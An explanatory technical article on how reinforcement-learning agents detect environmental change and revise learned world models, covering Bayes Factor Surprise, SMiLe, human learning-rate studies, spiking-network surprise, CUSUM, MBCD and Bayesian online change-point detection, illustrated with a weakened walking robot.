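# Surprise-gated revision of world models in continual and model-based reinforcement learning

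## What is a world model, and why might an agent need to revise it?

Surprise-gated revision is a family of methods for keeping a learned model of the world up to date. An agent (a robot, or a program that chooses actions) uses such a model to predict the results of its actions. Sooner or later a prediction fails, and the agent needs a rule for whether to keep trusting the model or change it. Surprise-gated methods compute a number from the failure, called the surprise, and a second rule, called the gate, uses that number to set how much the model changes. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and much of their mathematics comes from statistics and brain research.

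### Acting with a learned model

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the reward for that action in that state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) starts from a joint probability of the next state and the reward, and recovers the transition function by summing over the rewards. A world model that predicts both is a learned approximation of that joint function. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called a policy. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with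 the largest expected sum of rewards.

In a simulated walking robot, for example, the state consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the posture of the body. An action is a command to each motor, the simulated physics determines the transition function, and the reward is high when the robot is upright and moving forward. If every motor loses half its strength, the same command produces half the push. This changes the transition function but not the reward function.

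The robot isn't given its transition function. A model-based agent learns one from experience and can use it in two ways. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) defines *decision-time planning* as computation that selects one action for the current state. Model predictive control is a common form of it. As Murphy describes it, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over a short horizon, takes the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. In *background planning*, the agent generates imaginary experience from the model and trains a policy on it.

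The difference matters when the model is wrong. A decision-time planner benefits from a corrected model at its next step, but an agent that plans in the background acts from a policy it has already learned. Correcting the model does not change that agent's behaviour until it retrains the policy on new simulated experience.

### Inside a latent world model

DreamerV3 is an agent of the background kind, and several recent studies of model revision build on it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe an agent that compresses each observation into an internal code, the latent state, and makes its predictions in that code. Its main parts are these:

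- The encoder turns the current observation x, together with a running memory h, into a code z.
- The latent dynamics have two pieces. A recurrent network updates h from the previous memory, code and action, and a predictor then guesses the next z from h alone, before the observation comes in.
- The reward head reads a predicted reward from h and z. A similar head predicts whether the episode will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the observation, which forces the code to hold on to information.
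- The actor is the policy. It trains on imagined trajectories with a horizon of 16 steps, helped by a critic that estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. In the real environment it picks actions without looking ahead.
- The replay buffer stores past experience. Training draws on it uniformly, without preferring one stored stretch to another, apart from a queue that puts the newest trajectories into each batch first.

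At each moment, the model produces two versions of the code, one guessed from memory and one computed by the encoder once the observation arrives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives the gap between them. Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics to shrink this gap, so a DreamerV3 agent already computes a prediction error as part of ordinary learning. They switch this training signal off when the gap falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), to prevent codes that are easy to predict only because they contain no information.

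Weakening the robot's motors makes only some of these components inaccurate. The encoder can still recognize a bent knee, and the reward head still correctly predicts reward for an upright posture. But the latent dynamics predict strides that the motors can no longer produce, and the actor learned its gait from those predictions. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) uses this difference to explain why a learned representation can remain usable after such a shift while the transition model has to be relearned. The argument applies to motor faults and changes in gravity, but a scratched camera lens would affect the encoder first. Even a motor fault can affect the encoder somewhat, because the encoder takes the memory h as an input and the inaccurate dynamics help produce h.

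### How a world can change

An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent a fault that changes how the environment behaves, because its transition function never changes. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting a hidden parameter govern what the agent observes. At each step, the parameter takes a new value from a prior distribution with probability p, and otherwise stays the same. Setting p to zero gives the ordinary process. The framework models abrupt change. Each new value is independent of the old one, so there is no special provision for slow wear or for a world that returns to an earlier state.

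A failed gearbox could halve the effective strength of a robot's motors in an instant, wear could do it over months, and a heavy load could have a similar effect for as long as the robot carries it. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate versions of all three. In one condition, the motors drop permanently to half their gain. In another, the gain switches between full and half every 20,000 frames of simulation. In a third, the friction between foot and ground drifts down from 0.7 towards 0.01. Only in the switching condition will knowledge that is out of date now be correct again later, which matters for how an agent revises its model.

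An agent may also need to work out which part of the process changed. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) allows for changes in the transitions, in the rewards, or in the mechanism that turns states into observations. If an operator began to reward the robot for walking backwards, the robot's predictions about its own joints would remain correct and only the reward head would be wrong. But a change in dynamics can also cause a reward error, so tracking observation and reward errors separately may not reveal which part changed. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) track both errors in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*. When they halved the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walker, the reward error rose quickly because the walker kept losing its balance, even though the reward function had not changed.

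*Continual reinforcement learning* is the setting in which such changes keep coming and the agent keeps learning. Domberg and Schildbach note that the field has not agreed on one definition and also uses other names, such as "lifelong" and "never-ending" learning. Mesbah and Wu define it formally using the contextual Markov decision process, which Murphy defines as one whose dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter called the context. A continual problem is then a sequence of contexts, which need not be independent or come from the same distribution. When a new context arrives, the agent may be able to reuse what it knows, or it may have to adapt part of it or learn something new. The weakened robot seems to need adaptation, because its legs have the same shape and gravity is unchanged, but the relation between command and force has shifted.

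### Noise, ignorance and change

A failed prediction on its own is weak evidence of change. The transition function is probabilistic, so even a perfect model will often predict the wrong outcome. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of leaves rustling in the wind. A system that predicts raw pixels will be wrong about the leaves every time, however many trees it has seen. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, and more data doesn't reduce it. Predictions can also fail because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and shrinks with more data. A robot that has only walked on flat floors will predict badly on stairs, but those errors don't mean that its motors have failed.

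Mesbah and Wu measured this kind of ignorance in a small grid world of four rooms. They trained world models in one room and tested them in the others, where the rules of movement were identical. Prediction error rose in the unfamiliar rooms when the observations gave the agent's global position and direction, but stayed much more stable when they gave distances to nearby obstacles. So an agent's errors can jump when it enters a new room even though the rules have not changed, partly because of how the agent represents what it sees.

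A small calculation separates the three sources of error. Suppose the robot predicts a quantity by averaging n past measurements, each with noise variance σ², and that the true value has since shifted by an amount M. The expected squared error of its next prediction is

σ² + σ²/n + M².

The first term is noise, the second is ignorance and the third is change. More experience of the old world shrinks only the second term. The agent observes only the total, so any gate has to infer from the pattern of errors over time which term is responsible.

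### Why more training may not be enough

If the agent keeps training as usual after the motor fault, its new experience goes into a replay buffer filled mostly with experience from before the fault. In Yang's experiments, the buffer holds about 150,000 transitions (single steps of experience) when the fault occurs. After another 10,000 steps, uniform sampling still draws fifteen old transitions for every new one. A model that fitted the average would estimate the motors' strength at about 97% of the original, when it is actually 50%. Even with as much new data as old, the estimate would be 75%.

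Yang and colleagues give a formula for this. Let the agent estimate one number from n₀ old and n₁ new observations, with weight β on the old ones. The mean squared error of the estimate is

β²M² + β²σ²/n₀ + (1 − β)²σ²/n₁.

The first term is the bias from data that no longer applies, and the other two are the effect of noise. The weight that makes the total smallest is

β = (σ²/n₁) / (M² + σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁).

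If nothing has changed, M is zero and the best weight on the old data is n₀/(n₀ + n₁), which is its share of the buffer, so uniform replay is the right policy. If the robot's original motor strength is taken as 1, so that M is 0.5, and the noise variance is assumed to be 1, the best weight on the 150,000 old transitions is about 0.0004, whereas uniform sampling gives them 0.94. If the motors had lost only 1% of their strength, the best weight would have been a little under one half. Old experience can therefore help or hurt depending on the size of the change, and an agent that discards all of it after each small disturbance will have noisier estimates.

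Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the nonlinearity of neural networks and the way a changing policy alters the data. A recurrent model might also learn to tell strong motors from weak ones by the last few steps, and then it wouldn't need to average the two. But a stale buffer also affects the actor, because DreamerV3 starts its imagined trajectories from replayed experience, so the actor practises from situations a strong robot got into. Old data does hold back adaptation in at least some cases, since Yang and colleagues find that a weakened walker that keeps training with its full buffer stays stuck at a low return.

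### Four uses of surprise

To do something other than continue training, the agent needs a signal, and surprise is the usual candidate. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure the mismatch between prediction and observation, while others measure how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs. Surprise also serves several purposes, and methods that look similar can use it for opposite ones.

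One purpose of measuring surprise is exploration. The agent receives prediction error as an extra reward, so it seeks out places where its model predicts badly. This can leave it stuck watching the rustling leaves, because their motion stays unpredictable.

Surprise can also be used to choose what to store in memory, as Gorlo and colleagues do for long robot runs. They encode the video with a pretrained network, keep a running mean and standard deviation of the last 64 codes, and define surprise as the average distance of the new code from the mean, in standard deviations. They store the frames where surprise peaks above a threshold, about 1.7% of the total. A language model using these memories answered 79.6% of questions about the run correctly, compared with 76.1% when the same memory budget was used for evenly spaced moments. Surprise never changes the network that produces the codes.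 Curious Replay, a method they cite, is closer to revision because it uses the world model's training loss to choose which stored experiences to train on again.

Surprise can also be a reason to throw an observation away. If a loose cable makes a joint sensor report an impossible angle, the robot should ignore the reading and keep its model.

The remaining purpose is to revise the model itself, as in Domberg and Schildbach's system. Their agent predicts the next 15 steps, then computes the mean absolute error against what happened, separately for observations and rewards. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the agent resumes DreamerV3's normal training of the world model and the policy, excluding transitions from before the change. This gate is either on or off, while some others set an adaptation rate between 0 and 1.

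Any such agent must make three decisions. It must first judge whether there has been a change, as opposed to a stumble on gravel or a first encounter with stairs. If there has, it must decide what to revise, which could be the stored data, the latent dynamics or the entire model. It must also decide what to protect. The robot may want its old gait back after a repair, and it should presumably still try to walk forward. But in an agent like DreamerV3, the reward head predicts reward from the same latent state that revision alters, so retraining the model can change which situations the head scores as good even if the goal hasn't changed.

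## How much should one surprising observation change what an agent believes?

Suppose a walking robot measures how many centimetres each stride falls short of its usual length. Strides vary, so these numbers scatter around zero. Then one stride falls 5 cm short. The robot could average this measurement with the earlier ones, which would change its estimate only a little, or it could set the earlier ones aside and start again from this one. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019) show in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* that when the world can change abruptly, Bayes' rule prescribes a weighted mix of these two updates, and a particular measure of surprise determines the weight.

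### From Bayes' rule to an adaptation rate

Their model is the earlier one of abrupt change. A hidden parameter θ (here the robot's true average shortfall) changes with probability p_c before each observation y, and each new value is drawn from a prior distribution π₀. After t observations, the agent's belief is a probability distribution π_t over the possible values of θ.

By the time the next stride arrives, a change may already have happened, so the agent can't carry π_t forward as it stands. What it should expect of θ is

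(1 − p_c) π_t(θ) + p_c π₀(θ).

Bayes' rule multiplies this by P(y | θ), the probability of the observation for a given θ, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. If nothing changed, the observation joins the old evidence:

π_int(θ) = P(y | θ) π_t(θ) / P(y; π_t).

If there was a change, the old evidence no longer applies, and the agent starts again from the prior and this one observation:

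π_reset(θ) = P(y | θ) π₀(θ) / P(y; π₀).

The denominators are predictions. P(y; π_t) is the probability of y under the current belief, averaged over θ, and P(y; π₀) is its probability under the prior. Putting the two cases back together gives

π_{t+1}(θ) = [(1 − p_c) P(y; π_t) π_int(θ) + p_c P(y; π₀) π_reset(θ)] / [(1 − p_c) P(y; π_t) + p_c P(y; π₀)].

Now divide top and bottom by (1 − p_c) P(y; π_t). The weights then depend on the observation through a single ratio, which Liakoni and colleagues call the Bayes Factor Surprise:

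S = P(y; π₀) / P(y; π_t).

Let m = p_c / (1 − p_c), which is the odds of a change before the observation came in. The whole update becomes

π_{t+1}(θ) = (1 − γ) π_int(θ) + γ π_reset(θ), where γ = mS / (1 + mS).

Here γ is the adaptation rate, which equals the probability, given y, that a change has just happened. The rule is exact for any world of this kind, whatever the form of the noise or the prior. S follows from the derivation of this rule rather than from an intuitive definition of surprise.

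### The robot's stride in numbers

Let the robot's current prediction for the next shortfall be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm. Let the prior prediction, for a world that has just changed, be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 cm. Then S = 0.1 × exp(0.495 y²), which gives 0.16 for a shortfall of 1 cm, 8.6 for 3 cm and about 23,700 for 5 cm. The adaptation rate also depends on how often changes happen:

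| Chance of a change per stride (p_c) | γ at 1 cm | γ at 3 cm | γ at 5 cm | Shortfall at which γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.70 | 4.8 cm |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.996 | 3.7 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.9996 | 3.0 cm |

In the middle row, the rate rises from almost zero to almost one between 3 and 5 cm, much as it would with a threshold, although the calculation doesn't include one. Making changes a hundred times rarer moves the halfway point by only about a centimetre, because the tails of a normal distribution fall steeply. Noise with heavier tails would make the transition more gradual. At 1 cm, S is below one and γ is smaller than p_c, so an ordinary stride is mild evidence that nothing has changed.

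The robot still learns when γ is near zero. Suppose that noise accounts for 90% of the variance in its current prediction and uncertainty about θ for the other 10%, which is roughly the state of a robot that has seen nine strides. Integration alone then moves the estimate 10% of the way to each new observation, while a reset moves it 99% of the way. With p_c at 0.01, the three strides move the estimated average shortfall to 0.10, 0.51 and 4.94 cm, or 10%, 17% and 99% of the observed error. A robot with less experience would be less certain about θ, so its estimate would move further after small errors too.

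### What the observation is compared with

Studies of the brain usually measure surprise as Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it observed. Improbable events therefore score high even when they have no bearing on anything the agent believes. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, give the example of a driver who parks at a shopping mall next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate. Parking next to that exact car was very unlikely, but the driver had no expectation about which car would be there. The Bayes Factor Surprise, S, divides the observation's probability under the prior by its probability under the current belief. If the two are equal, S equals 1 and γ equals p_c, so the observation is no evidence for or against a change.

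The two measures can rank observations in opposite orders. Suppose the robot has come to expect a shortfall of 10 cm, give or take 1 cm, while its prior is still centred on zero. Shortfalls of 7 cm and 13 cm miss the prediction by the same distance. Shannon surprise is slightly higher for 13 cm (5.39 against 5.36), but the Bayes Factor Surprise is nearly twice as high for 7 cm (7.0 against 3.9). A fresh draw from the prior lands near 7 more often than near 13, so a reset explains the 7 cm shortfall better. Liakoni and colleagues propose using this asymmetry to test which measure pupil dilation and brain signals follow. They point out that earlier experiments couldn't tell the two measures apart, because they used priors that made all observations equally likely, which makes each measure a function of the other.

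Faraji and colleagues instead propose a measure of surprise that accounts for the agent's confidence. In their example, people are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One person is fairly sure it will be the first candidate and another has no opinion, but both give the second candidate a 25% chance. If the second candidate wins, Shannon surprise is the same for both people, yet it seems natural that the person who favored the first candidate should be more surprised. Their confidence-corrected surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's current belief to the belief that an observer with no prior opinion would form from this observation alone. It doesn't require an estimate of how often the world changes, which is an advantage because an agent seldom knows p_c.

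But confidence-corrected surprise always compares the agent with an observer that had no prior beliefs, so an observation can count as surprising even when it matches the agent's prediction exactly. In the stride example, an observation of exactly 0 cm, which is what the robot expected, still has a confidence-corrected surprise of about 0.65. The figure grows without limit as the robot becomes more certain, because a single noisy stride would leave an observer with no prior beliefs much less sure than the robot is.

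Faraji and colleagues base a learning rule, surprise minimization learning (SMiLe), on this measure. The rule considers all beliefs within a certain distance of the current one and picks the belief that would make the same observation least surprising if it recurred. The permitted distance grows with surprise. In effect, the logarithm of the new belief is a weighted average of the logarithms of the old belief and the blank observer's belief. When surprise is low, the agent mostly keeps its old belief. It never combines the new observation with the old evidence as ordinary Bayesian learning does. In simulations by Liakoni and colleagues, an agent using SMiLe had low error right after a change but high error later, because its belief never narrowed below a certain width.

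### Why exact updating becomes expensive

With the exact rule, memory use and computing time per step grow in proportion to the number of strides the robot has taken. After the surprising stride, the robot's belief has two peaks, one near the old average and one near the new observation. Each later stride adds another component to the belief, for the possibility that the last change happened on that stride. After 10,000 strides, the belief has 10,000 components. Liakoni and colleagues test three ways to stop this growth.

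Their variational SMiLe keeps a single hump. It averages the logarithms of π_int and π_reset instead of the beliefs themselves, and for the common families of distributions the result stays in the same family. The agent then only has to multiply the weight of all its past evidence by 1 − γ, make up the difference from the prior, and add the new observation at full weight. But it can't hold two hypotheses at once. For a shortfall of 4 cm, with p_c at 0.01, γ is 0.74. The exact belief puts 26% of its weight near 0.4 cm and 74% near 4 cm, with an average of 3.0 cm. Variational SMiLe with the same γ gives one hump centred at 1.2 cm, a value that neither hypothesis supports. The old belief dominates the average because it is much more precise. In practice m is a free parameter, and Liakoni and colleagues tune it to each environment. They concede that only simulations show that the result comes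 close to the exact belief.

Message passing with N components follows the exact calculation, which goes back to Adams and MacKay (2007), but greedily keeps only the N most likely change times. In a noisy world with rare changes, the hypothesis of a recent change starts with a tiny weight, so the agent may delete it before evidence can build up in its favour.

A particle filter instead keeps N randomly sampled histories. At each step, it computes γ from each history's belief and, with that probability, records in that history that a change has just happened. This gives unlikely hypotheses some chance of surviving, but the sampling adds noise.

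The main simulations had an agent track the mean of a normal distribution across thirty combinations of noise level and change rate, with runs of 100,000 to a million steps. Three methods had the smallest worst-case errors relative to the exact method: variational SMiLe, a particle filter with 20 particles, and a rule that Liakoni and colleagues adapted from earlier work on human learning. The particle filter's mean squared error exceeded the exact method's by at most 0.033, whereas always guessing the prior mean would give an error of 1. Message passing with 20 components also came close to the exact answer on average, but did worse when noise was high and changes were rare. A leaky integrator, which discounts old observations at a constant rate, couldn't both adapt quickly after a change and stay accurate between changes. In a second task, the agent estimated the probabilities of five outcomes.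 An older resampling scheme did best, and variational SMiLe came fourth but was the best of the methods that store only one component.

These results somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because each was given either the true change rate or a parameter tuned to it, and all except the leaky integrator were given the noise level. When Liakoni and colleagues fixed the assumed change rate at 0.004 in a nearly noiseless world and then raised the true rate, every method performed much worse. A wrong rate did less harm when noise was high. They suggest that an agent could re-estimate the change rate, p_c, about once every ten changes, but did not test this.

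All of this concerns an agent that watches a stream of numbers. A learned world model such as DreamerV3's can supply something like P(y; π_t), the probability of the latest observation under what it has learned, but it has no obvious counterpart to P(y; π₀). Predictions from an untrained copy of the network would contain no information about which faults a robot is likely to suffer. Liakoni and colleagues leave the use of S in model-based reinforcement learning to future work.

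### When the right response is to ignore the observation

So far, a fresh value of θ has lasted until the next change. Suppose instead that it lasts for one observation only, as when a loose cable corrupts a single reading. Liakoni and colleagues observe that the same algebra then gives the same S and the same γ, but with a different partner for integration:

π_{t+1}(θ) = (1 − γ) π_int(θ) + γ π_t(θ).

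The odds m are now the odds of an outlier, and γ is the weight on the belief held before the observation. If one reading in a hundred is an outlier, the 5 cm stride again gives a γ of 0.996, and the robot almost ignores it, moving its estimate by only 0.002 cm. When surprises usually signaled lasting changes, the estimate moved by 4.94 cm, an almost complete reset. The observation, prior belief and surprise are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about what surprising events usually are.

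A real robot can encounter both outliers and lasting changes. If outliers have a probability of 0.01 per stride and lasting changes 0.001, and both produce readings from the same wide distribution, then after the 5 cm stride the probability of an outlier is 91% and that of a change is 9%. A larger shortfall wouldn't help to tell them apart, because it would be equally likely under either explanation and the ratio would stay at ten to one. The robot needs the next few strides to distinguish them, so a gate in such a world has to accumulate evidence over several steps.

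A single prediction error can show that something unusual has happened, but how much to revise depends on knowledge about the environment that the error doesn't contain. This seriously limits any method that turns the error directly into an adaptation rate.

### Evidence from people

People adjust how much they learn from each observation. Foucault and Meyniel (2024) measured this in 96 participants in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*. Participants moved a slider to track a hidden quantity while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. The learning rate for each observation is the distance the slider moved divided by the error of the previous estimate. In one task, participants saw where snowballs landed and estimated the position of an unseen thrower, who sometimes moved. In the other, they saw blue or yellow draws from a hidden wheel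 and estimated the proportion of the wheel that was blue.

After the thrower moved, the average learning rate jumped to nearly 1 on the first snowball and soon fell back. After a change of wheel, it rose gently and was still above its usual level eight draws later. The formula for γ helps to explain the difference. The chance of either colour always lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so the most surprising draw is one that the participant thought 10% likely and the prior makes 50% likely, which gives an S of 5 at most. With changes on one draw in twenty, γ can't exceed about 0.21, so no single draw can justify a reset, whereas a snowball that lands far from the expected place can.

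Foucault and Meyniel then regressed the learning rates on an ideal Bayesian model's probability that a change had just happened (equivalent to γ) and its uncertainty before the observation. For snowballs, the standardized weights were 0.43 for change probability and 0.14 for uncertainty. For colours, they were 0.07 and 0.15. Uncertainty matters more when single observations are weak, because the evidence for a recent change then appears as a gradual widening of the belief.

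The participants' estimates correlated with the ideal ones at 0.96 for snowballs and 0.80 for colours. But the instructions had told them how the observations arose and that the hidden quantity might change without warning. So the experiment shows that people can follow something close to the Bayesian rule once they know these facts, but not how they would find out whether a stray snowball is an outlier or the start of a change.

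In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) studied a task closer to reinforcement learning. Twelve participants moved through ten images by clicking one of four buttons, looking for a goal image. Their first search took 118 clicks on average. After they had found the goal five times, the experimenters swapped two of the images without telling them. The next search took 68 clicks on average, and participants kept using what they knew about the unaffected images while quickly relearning the swapped ones.

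To explain these choices, Xu and colleagues compared thirteen algorithms. In the one that fitted best, the learning rate increased with surprise, from 0.06 for expected transitions to more than eight times that for very surprising ones. Versions with constant rates explained the first search after the swap significantly less well. The algorithm had a world model, but planning with it played only a small part in the choices. They depended mostly on action values learned directly from experience, without predicting the results of actions. The world model served mainly to detect surprise, which sped up the learning of both the action values and the model itself. This is of some interest for agents that plan in the background, where correcting the model doesn't by itself correct the behaviour.

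The sample of twelve people is small, and these learning rates come from a fitted model, whereas Foucault and Meyniel read theirs directly from the slider. The result also can't be used to choose between measures of surprise. Xu and colleagues use the Bayes Factor Surprise, but with a flat prior over the next image, this is a constant divided by the image's predicted probability, so it ranks events in the same order as Shannon surprise. The human evidence is much stronger for the idea that surprise controls the learning rate than for the particular ratio that Liakoni and colleagues derived.

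### Surprise in a network of model neurons

A brain would have to compute surprise without explicit probabilities. *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) presents SpikeSuM, a simulated network of spiking neurons that does this. Predictions excite one group of neurons and observations inhibit it, while observations excite a second group and predictions inhibit it. When prediction and observation match, excitation and inhibition roughly cancel and both groups are quiet. A mismatch makes one or both groups fire. Their summed activity is the surprise signal, which goes back to the whole network as a chemical signal and scales how fast the connections change.

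Barry and Gerstner tested the SpikeSuM network on sequences of 16 images in which each image had four possible successors, and the set of successors changed at random about once every thousand steps. SpikeSuM relearned faster than a network with a constant learning rate and settled at a lower error. It was only slightly less accurate than variational SMiLe and a Bayesian change-point method. Following a switch, a new transition appeared in the network's predictions after one presentation lasting a tenth of a second.

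This network computes surprise as a sum of mismatches rather than a ratio of probabilities, so ordinary randomness raises it too. Average activity settled at 375 spikes per second when each image had two possible successors and at 461 when it had four. Activity that signals a change in the first case is therefore closer to normal in the second. Barry and Gerstner optimized the learning parameters separately for each version of the task when they compared methods, although they also report that a network with fixed parameters still worked when the number of successors went from one to two within a single rule.

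They also asked 85 people to report how surprised they felt while watching similar sequences. Reported surprise rose sharply among the 60 participants for whom the sequence's rule changed after 150 images, and their ratings correlated with the network's signal at 0.76. Among the other 25, whose rule never changed, surprise fell slowly and the correlation was 0.84.

The basic network overwrites each old rule with the new one, as a reset does, which is wasteful if the old rule comes back. Barry and Gerstner therefore built a second version with several modules, in which only the module with the smallest prediction error learns. When a familiar rule returned, the network switched back to the module that had stored it, and the surprise signal was weaker than for an unfamiliar rule. This version works well only if it has at least as many modules as there are rules.

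## How can an agent detect that the world has changed?

A robot can't tell from one short stride whether a cable is loose or a motor has weakened, so it has to add up evidence over several strides. A sequential test does this by taking one observation at a time and, after each one, either raising an alarm or waiting for more data. A test that raises alarms readily catches real changes early but also raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, treats this trade-off as the central problem in designing such tests.

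### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page published the best-known sequential test, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It needs two probability models, p₀ for the world as it has been and p₁ for the world after the change. For each observation y, the test computes the log-likelihood ratio log(p₁(y) / p₀(y)), which is positive when p₁ explains the observation better. It keeps a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log(p₁(y_t) / p₀(y_t))), with W_0 = 0.

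The test signals a change when W exceeds a threshold h. For an agent with a world model, y is the next state and reward, and both probabilities depend on the current state and action. Before a change, the log ratio is negative on average. Without the max, the total would keep falling during a long period without a change, and after a later change it would have to rise all the way back before the test could detect it.

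Suppose a healthy robot's stride shortfalls follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, and a weakened motor would move the mean to 2 cm. The log-likelihood ratio for a shortfall of y cm is then 2y − 2. On average, a healthy stride lowers the running total by 2, though never below zero, and a stride with a weak motor raises it by 2. A single corrupted reading of 5 cm adds 8, which about four healthy strides remove.

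To choose h, define the false-alarm rate α as one divided by the average number of steps before the test raises an alarm in a world that never changes. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that setting h = |log α| keeps the rate at or below α. After a real change, the total rises on each step by the average log ratio under the new dynamics, which is the KL divergence of the new dynamics from the old, so

detection delay ≈ h / D_KL(p₁ ‖ p₀).

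In the stride example, the divergence is 2 nats, so reaching a threshold of 100 takes about 50 strides. Reaching a threshold of 6.9, which permits one false alarm per thousand strides, would take only three or four, but the one corrupted reading would then set off the alarm.

Doubling the threshold h doubles the detection delay but reduces the false-alarm rate to its square. A very high threshold therefore adds little delay when the change is large but a lot when it is small. The survey's example is a mean shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which supplies only 0.005 nats per observation. By the same formula, detecting this shift would take about 1,400 observations with a threshold of 6.9 and 20,000 with a threshold of 100.

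Lorden judged tests by their expected delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst possible time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts how he showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard. As the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero, so does the largest fraction by which any other test with the same false-alarm limit could shorten CUSUM's delay.

### When the models are learned

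These results assume that p₀ and p₁ are both known. But an agent has only an estimate of p₀, learned from experience, and no estimate of p₁ unless it has been in the changed world before.

An inaccurate p₀ can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot's strides have always fallen short by 1.2 cm on average, but its model puts the average at 0. Each stride then adds 0.4 to W on average, and W passes 100 after about 250 strides although nothing has changed. A higher threshold only postpones the false alarm. An inaccurate p₁ can make the test miss a real change. If a motor fault shortens strides by 0.8 cm when the test was designed for 2 cm, W falls by 0.4 per stride on average, and the fault may go unnoticed for a very long time. In general, W drifts upwards whenever the distribution of observations is closer to p₁ than to p₀ in KL divergence, whether or not there has been a change. A robot that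 meets stairs for the first time can therefore trigger the alarm, because its p₀ was never accurate on stairs.

### One total for each known context

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, adapt CUSUM to learned models. Their system, Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), keeps a model bank. Each context has five neural networks that predict the mean and variance of the next state and reward, and MBCD combines them into one normal distribution, which is wider where the networks disagree. For every context k in the bank, MBCD keeps its own running total:

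W_k ← max(0, W_k + log(p_k(y) / p_current(y))).

When a total exceeds h, the agent switches to the context with the highest total and resets all the totals. If the robot has walked with a weak motor before, the bank already contains the p₁ that CUSUM requires.

For a context the agent has never met, MBCD keeps a further total, W_new. In place of p₁ it uses a normal distribution with the current model's variances, centred δ standard deviations away from whatever the agent has just observed. If that offset applies in each of the d dimensions of the prediction, the log ratio simplifies to

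½ (r₁² + … + r_d² − d δ²),

where r_i is the prediction error in dimension i, measured in predicted standard deviations. W_new therefore rises when the typical standardized error is larger than δ, and the agent needs no description of the new world.

Alegre and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. Adding the reward makes d 18, and they set δ to 2. If the current model is accurate, the squared standardized errors average 1 and the total falls by 27 per step until it reaches zero. If a fault raises the typical error to 3 standard deviations, the total rises by 45 per step and passes a threshold of 100 on the third step.

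The stand-in distribution moves with the observation, so it gives every possible observation the same density. It isn't a true probability distribution, so Lorden's proof doesn't cover W_new. The statistic also depends heavily on the predicted variances. If the networks predicted standard deviations less than half the real ones, ordinary noise would push the total upwards even if the world hadn't changed.

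Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that the theory treats the models as known. To address this, MBCD has a warm-up period in each new context, and doesn't compute its change statistics until the networks disagree little enough to suggest that they have learned the context. MBCD would miss a second change during the warm-up, but Alegre and colleagues argue that any method has to assume some limit on how often contexts change, because none could cope with arbitrarily fast changes.

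They also set the threshold very high, at 100 for the half-cheetah and 1,000 for a simpler maze task. In theory, a threshold of 100 permits about one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps. That figure means little with learned models, but a high threshold still gives some protection against brief runs of bad predictions. Detection delays were short even so, with the totals in their plots crossing the threshold within a few steps of a change.

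MBCD did not treat one change, a headwind against the half-cheetah, as a new context, and kept using its model of the default one. Alegre and colleagues explain that the wind hardly altered the transitions and that one policy worked well in both conditions. They describe δ as the smallest change worth detecting, so missing a change like this is partly by design.

### Tracking every possible change time

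Bayesian online change-point detection takes a different route and needs no p₁. It is the exact updating rule from the previous section, organized by *run length*, the number of steps since the last change. Adams and MacKay give the recursion in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007):

P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = Σ P(r_t | r_{t−1}) P(x_t | r_{t−1}, x^(r)) P(r_{t−1}, x_{1:t−1}),

where the sum runs over all values of the previous run length r_{t−1}, and x^(r) is the data from the current run. The last factor is the weight that each run length had before the new observation. The middle factor scores the observation by how well the data from that run alone predicted it. The remaining factor says how run lengths evolve: r either grows by one or drops to zero, and the probability of a drop is the hazard. A constant hazard corresponds to the fixed change probability p_c used earlier.

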